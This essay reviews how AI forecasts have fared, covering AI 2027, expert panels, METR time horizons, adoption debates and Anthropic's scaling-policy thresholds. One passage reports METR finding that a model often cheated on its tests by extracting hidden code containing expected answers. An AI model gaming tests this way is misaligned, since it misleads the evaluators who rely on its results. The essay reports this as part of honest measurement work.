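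The 65% depends on how the team averaged its results. It weighted each category of prediction equally, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Weighting the 15 individual predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The team gave computing power less weight because it is more interested in what AI can do. That is reasonable, but a critic or an admirer could have chosen a different average. The team had also published a graph of AI's time horizon that contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the team's model implied.

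Some of AI 2027's predictions were far off. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Its revenue prediction was closer. It predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

The authors judged most of the story's descriptions to be on schedule too. They had predicted that AI assistants able to order food or book travel would struggle to find users, while programming agents would begin to change how software companies work. However, they had expected OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind, and the leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of one another. They also admitted that some descriptions were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025.

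FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who contributed to the original timelines, lists further parallels. In the scenario, a model trained to write code is also good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch acknowledges that a story's accuracy is hard to measure. A long story contains so many details that some will probably come true, and readers tend to remember those, so the numerical predictions are a better test.

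In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The new figure is not directly comparable with the old one because the team had dropped some predictions whose dates had passed. These included its predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which it had done badly, and of computing power for late 2025, on which it had mostly done well.

The team said its biggest error was predicting that AI would become much more important to the public. The survey it used as a measure showed no increase. The team now wonders whether it should have picked another measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it did a year earlier. That may be right, but the prediction as written still failed. The team had also expected China's government to have combined the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026, but has seen no sign of this.

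### Dates that moved in both directions

The authors also moved their own dates later during 2025, because progress was slightly slower than they had expected and they had improved their forecasting models. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed course in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his date earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. Both had been impressed by new coding agents and by faster growth in the length of the tasks AI could complete. The FutureSearch forecaster, who had been more sceptical, moved from 2032 to 2031. In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again.

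Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates both earlier and later, and gave reasons each time. Some critics see changing dates as a sign that forecasters are making them up, but it would be more suspicious if the dates had moved a year later every year. Still, a change of a year and a half within three months shows how uncertain the dates are.

Their future forecasts will also be harder to score. Since August they have been predicting what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI development and the predicted dates pass, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome alone whether the forecast was wrong.

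### An expert panel and the Millennium problems

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying experts (computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry), along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 339 experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

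One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median estimates as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

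Many of the optimists cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics replied that the problems needed new concepts, which AI had shown no sign of producing. They also pointed out that only one of the seven had been solved in 25 years. That rate reflected the pace of human mathematicians, so it was a poor guide to what AI could do.

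AI solved the first of these problems about a year after the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in a finite time under these equations. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (2026), the company ran its system on all six open problems and had a solution after about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

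### Why 60% was not an error

Most of a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions should come true, so a single one coming true is little evidence that the forecaster should have said 90%. A proof in 2026 is also consistent with a forecast of "by 2040".

The earlier dates are more useful for judging whether the panel was too cautious. The table shows the Brier score for each of the median expert's forecasts, depending on how the question resolves.

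| Deadline | Median forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the question had been only when a proof would appear, the panel would have done badly on the first two dates and fairly well on the third. It expected the right outcome, but later than it came. One event happening after being given a 10% chance doesn't prove that the panel forecast poorly, but it fits with the tournament, where forecasters also underestimated AI's ability at mathematics.

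The question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reporting a solution. Its prize rules require a proof to appear in a journal, win general acceptance and then stand for at least two years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because a proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, largely because he took Hassabis seriously.

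The 2027 question could therefore resolve as "no" even though AI has already solved two of the problems. It might still resolve as "yes", because the panel's rules require a reported solution and do not mention the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the Riemann announcement was "of historic significance" but had not decided whether to award the prize.

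This also makes the panel's error smaller than it looks. Anyone who applied the two-year rule as Mayland did would have taken "by 2030" to mean a proof published by about the end of 2028. On that reading, the median expert gave a 20% chance to a proof within about three years, and the proof came within one. Forecasters who ignored the rule were answering a different question, and the median combines both groups' answers.

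Other forecasters who had much more recent evidence were surprised too. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On Metaculus (2024), the median forecast from just 17 forecasters was December 2035 for a stricter event, in which AI solves one of the problems independently and a journal publishes the proof.

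### What the panel expects next

The panel gave its latest AGI dates in April and May 2026, before either proof. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

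These dates are easy to misread because they apply only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who shares the median expert's views on both whether and when that happens gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80% chance for the whole century, and about a 20% chance by 2039.

A shorter-range forecast from the same survey had nearly come true before the survey closed. When the survey began, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability was one that takes a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts in 2022, but in this survey they expected slightly longer tasks and slightly earlier AGI.

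The panel's AGI dates can't be scored for years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify this lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They also show how much answers depend on the question. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Employers would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long delay. Since the previous survey, the first date had moved 13 years earlier and the second had moved 48 years earlier.

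### Who was too early and who was too late

Two other scorecards contain more forecasts that expected events too soon. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, it scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics and on investment. Many of the failed predictions came true later. In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, which had happened by 2022.

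AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims. Of the five it had settled by September, only one was correct. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and deliberately picks the loudest claims, so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

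| Forecasters | What they forecast | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Chess | Decades too early |
| Tournament participants, 2022 | AI test scores and mathematics | Too low, especially superforecasters |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Benchmarks | Close overall |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Revenue | Too low by almost half |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Public concern | About three times too high |
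| AI 2027's authors, 2025 | Overall pace of progress | Somewhat too fast |
| AI 2027's authors, 2025 | Public salience | Too high |
| Expert panel, 2025 | A Millennium problem | Too late |
| Prominent individuals | AI overtaking professions or all humans | Too early |

Superforecasters and experts from many fields underestimated how well AI would do on tasks with clear right answers, such as tests and mathematical proofs. People who expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately, but they overestimated how much the public would care. AI 2027 also overestimated how quickly China's government would act. Revenue grew faster than even people expecting fast progress had predicted, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that AI's abilities grow faster than its effects on the world. Customers can start paying for a useful product within weeks, whereas public priorities and government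 policy usually take longer to change.

These groups answered different questions in different years, so the comparison cannot show that enthusiasts are better forecasters in general. But if the expert panel gives a date for a machine-checkable achievement in mathematics or programming, its record is a reason to expect the achievement sooner. There is less reason to adjust its 2050 date for AGI in the same way, because AGI requires AI to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the dates predicted for AI overtaking whole professions have tended to be too early.

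## From benchmark trends to changes in society

A forecaster can be right about AI's test scores and badly wrong about when society will change. After a system passes a test, companies still have to find uses for it, customers have to trust it and employers have to reorganise work around it. Benchmarks don't measure any of this. METR's time horizon comes closer than most because it rates AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Matt Shumer's essay and AI 2027 both relied on this measure.

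### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For other tasks METR relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

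p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
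|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

By comparison, the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, according to Understanding AI.

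The two Mythos figures imply that β is about 0.8. On that curve, the model would complete 91% of one-hour tasks and 34% of 40-hour tasks. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes, although METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure that accurately.

The figures for the newest models are also the least reliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours. The estimates also depend on how METR counts cheating. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating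 as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

### How far the date moves

If a time horizon keeps doubling every D days, the wait until it reaches a target is:

D × log₂(target/current horizon)

METR's January update gave doubling times of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. Metavert puts the current figure for the period since 2023 at 129 days. In the table, which starts from Mythos Preview in April 2026, a month of work is 160 hours and a year is 2,000.

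| Milestone | Doubling every 89 days | Every 129 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | January 2027 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | August 2027 | April 2028 | April 2029 |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | December 2027 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | July 2028 | July 2029 | April 2031 |

The dates in each row differ only because they assume different doubling times, and the gap between them grows with the distance to the target. The gap is 11 months for month-long tasks at 50% success and almost three years for year-long tasks at 80%. The dates also depend on the starting point, which is uncertain. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year at 129 days per doubling.

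Even a forecast for the same year can go wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but the forecaster raised the figure in case growth was speeding up. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was already about 12 hours, so reaching 24 would take only one more doubling, with ten months left in the year.

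### Whether growth is levelling off

All these dates assume that exponential growth continues. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a sigmoid fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential curve does. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. Growth starts to slow at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, which their fit put at 6 June 2025. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they offered no forecast of their own.

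METR generally responds to sigmoid fits by saying that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that when only the early part of a sigmoid is visible, tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. The sigmoid did fit better when measured by squared error in minutes. But a 20% error is over half an hour for a recent model and about one minute for GPT-4, so the newest models almost entirely determined the fit.

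Later models provide a better test of the simple sigmoid. METR's original figures were 94 minutes for a model from April 2025 and 138 minutes for one from August. A simple sigmoid with its inflection point between them would level off at roughly three to five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the month the paper appeared, and even the lower limit for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. METR's new tasks raised some estimates, including GPT-5's by 55%, but these increases are too small to reconcile the curve with the later results.

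Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a system's basic ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that AI companies began training models to do in 2024. When one technology slows, another can take over, so growth looks exponential until the breakthroughs stop. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as others. Both analyses attribute the recent growth largely to reasoning, but neither shows whether another technology will take over when the gains from reasoning run out.

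### Tasks inside AI companies

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared benchmark trends with data on how AI performs inside the companies that make it. OpenAI had published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths, and Google had published a similar chart for one period. AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Extrapolations of METR's measure gave roughly six and nine hours respectively, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

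METR had already explained part of this gap. It says its task times are for a new employee or an outside contractor, and someone who knows the project may be much faster, by as much as ten times according to Naam. A tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. METR's tasks are also neater than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks rarely penalize mistakes or require working with anyone else.

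An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are vague or a tool is broken. The AI must then complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the Mythos curve, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from about three hours to 33 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, so the 16 minutes depends partly on how common they were.

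A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the dates by about five doublings, or 21 months at 129 days per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon for real work at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the delay would get longer every year. But the data cover only four months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

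METR has started to test messier work. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results of an updated evaluation. The evaluation includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

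### How much evidence there is

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covered 62 AI systems, using records up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon. Companies had mostly kept the computing figures for closed models secret, and none of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a time horizon. These gaps make it very hard to say how much progress another tenfold increase in computing power would bring.

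Of the 71 main measurements, 52 (73%) also came from METR. They share the same tasks and human completion times, so they are not independent checks. If METR had overestimated every task's length by 50%, the doubling time would not change, but if it had overestimated long tasks by a larger percentage than short ones, progress would look faster than it was. METR has the fewest human completion times for its longest tasks.

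Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured with both its old and its new set of tasks. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. That alone would shorten METR's old doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to about 137, close to the new figure of 131. The change of tasks could therefore account for most of the apparent speed-up. With only seven models, the estimate is rough, and the true effect could be much smaller.

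Costa concludes that forecasting is still possible, but that every forecast date depends on the test and version used. The missing computing figures are less of a problem for METR's extrapolation, which uses only release dates, but the reliance on one organisation's tasks affects it directly.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could keep shrinking. METR studied internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors). METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's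 index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this estimate.

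METR cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The evidence that Anthropic's scores rose faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI was the main reason.

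Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. Those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but they are compatible with a doubling overall. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by:

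1/(1 − s + s/k)

If AI makes its share of the work 12 times faster (k = 12), that share (s) must be about 55% to double the overall speed. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2 times. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work. The rest could include waiting for experiments or deciding which ones are worth running, and AI's poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that it was not yet ready to make such decisions. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and was not confident.

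If the acceleration lasted and halved the 129-day doubling time, AI would reach 80% success on year-long tasks in late 2027 instead of July 2029. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because the 129-day trend already includes some of the faster period and Anthropic's index is a different measure from METR's time horizon.

### From capability to paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to commercial work than METR's tasks are. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid for. An AI agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

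This is evidence against the idea that AI improves quickly only on work a computer can mark. But a freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so it leaves out much of what employees do, such as finding out what a client really wants.

A higher success rate can suddenly make AI worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, and a client tries AI first and hires the freelancer only if the AI fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client saves an average of $25 per project in freelancer fees, so running the AI and checking its work must cost less than that. At 41.3%, they can cost up to $413. Checking a design or a video might easily cost more than $25 and less than $413. Use could therefore grow slowly while AI improves quickly, and then jump.

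Revenue shows that many customers already find AI worth paying for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Combined growth can rise even if no company speeds up, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company with 90% of sales grows 3.5-fold a year and its rival grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from 4.2-fold in the first year to 6.6-fold in the third.

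Revenue is also a poor measure of effects on the whole economy. The $30.4 billion a year that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 0.1% of American output. Customers may gain far more than they pay, or they may be paying for experiments they later abandon.

### Jobs in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low by historical standards, but hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

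The count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than weak sales. The count also misses companies that use AI instead of hiring graduates, since they lay nobody off. Goldman thinks AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. These losses could be serious for the people affected without visibly raising the national unemployment rate.

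AI is also creating jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its trend. This is more than the number of layoffs counted, but the difference between the two figures is not AI's net effect on jobs. The layoff count leaves out unfilled vacancies, and many of the construction jobs will end when the data centres are finished.

### Whether AI will shorten the usual delay

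In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They argue that faster invention does little to speed up the later stages, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

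People who expect a much faster transition think AI could speed up both its own development and its adoption. In Rodriguez's account of recursive self-improvement, each model does more of the research than the last, so the next one arrives sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would need little reorganisation to use an AI that could join a team like a remote employee. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, a sufficiently capable AI might write the software that connects it to a company's systems and learn the company's routines.

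If a capability were three years away and society then needed 15 years to adopt it, doubling the speed of research would shorten the total from 18 years to 16.5. If AI also halved the adoption time, the total would fall to nine years. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept METR's estimate for Anthropic and still expect a slow transition, because METR measured only the pace of research.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the following.

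| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Those who expect a fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| How long large economic effects take after AI becomes capable | Decades | A few years or less |
| What happens to office work | People increasingly specify and supervise what AI does | AI takes over whole jobs, including most of the supervision |
| Whether AI will far surpass trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests | No | Yes, as part of superintelligence |

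Both sides can explain the low unemployment of late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow, and many of their opponents expect the largest effects only after AI has automated most AI research. Rising benchmark scores and revenue don't show which side is right either, because neither side predicts that they will stop rising.

Events that only one side expects would be more informative. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely automated research was to make AI progress more than three times as fast. It asked separately whether such a speed-up would have extreme social effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. A threefold speed-up without unusual social effects would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the speed of adoption determines how fast AI changes society. The freelance market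 could provide evidence sooner, since clients can switch to AI without reorganising a company. If agents came to match professionals on nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index and clients still hired about as many freelancers several years later, it would be hard to argue that AI had removed the usual delay in adoption.

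## Warnings tied to thresholds agreed in advance

If people can name events that would settle an argument about AI, they can also decide beforehand what to do if one happens. This is the main remedy that researchers and companies propose for fading alarm. For example, a riverside town might agree that the fire chief will close the low road whenever the river reaches four metres at the bridge, and that the council will review this threshold every spring. The road then closes however calm people feel that night. The threshold doesn't move when people's idea of a normal river changes, and nobody has to risk looking foolish by raising the alarm first. It also turns a slow rise into a yes-or-no event, which people tend to notice more.

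| Part | In the town | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Height of the river at the bridge | The flood comes from a blocked drain instead |
| Threshold | Four metres | The mark is too high to leave time, or the gauge is too inaccurate to show whether the river has reached it |
| Action | Closing the low road | Closing it turns out to cost more than the town will accept |
| Responsible party | The fire chief | The chief lacks the authority, or owns a shop on the road |
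| Date of review | Every spring | Nobody corrects an outdated figure, or the council raises it as the water rises |

Reviewing the thresholds is the hardest part to get right. Thresholds that can't be changed will eventually be wrong, but if they can be changed, people are most tempted to relax them just when they are about to reach them.

### Anthropic's first thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were mostly chat programs. Under the policy, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, for instance at helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic defined the first few sets of safeguards in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company also committed to pause development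 and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Some of this worked. Reviewing its own record, Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

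The thresholds were much less useful for persuading anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act when a model crossed a threshold, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which is sensible when safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. But a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking competitors to slow down.

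Other measures of AI have the same problem. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Mythos Preview at between about 8 and 55 hours. A company that had promised to act at 24 hours would not have known from this estimate whether to act.

### The end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

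Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development before reaching the higher levels, where a pause was most likely to matter. Critics see this as proof that thresholds are moved as they get closer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* calls the pause a core commitment. Anthropic replies that the early thresholds were badly specified, because nobody in 2023 knew how to measure dangerous abilities or which safeguards would be possible. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

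The reply is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a vague threshold can be clarified without removing the action attached to it. Anthropic removed the pause mainly because of competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company should avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is to Ulysses, who knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing, so he had his sailors tie him up beforehand.

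Competition is still a serious objection, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. It expected that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate safeguards. That forecast was wrong. Other forecasters also overestimated how much of a public priority AI would become.

A company could apply stricter thresholds at once, but looser ones only after a fixed delay and with an outside reviewer's agreement. This could make honest corrections easier to distinguish from convenient ones.

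### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, the company announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

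A threshold that includes expectations gives people more time to prepare, but it depends on the company's own forecast, which outsiders have little way to check.

Anthropic announced several precautions on 30 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company will not use any model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable until 14 days after that model is trained. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

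We can't credit the delay to the threshold. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had recently postponed training a new model by more than a month, apparently the same delay. Concern about faster research didn't hold up its products either, as it released two new models the day before it announced that it had met the threshold.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

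### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that the pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They also complain that, without a common standard, they make such decisions not knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

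OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models learn first by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text they have not seen. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

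log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which means it typically gave the correct token a 37% chance. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76, or 47%.

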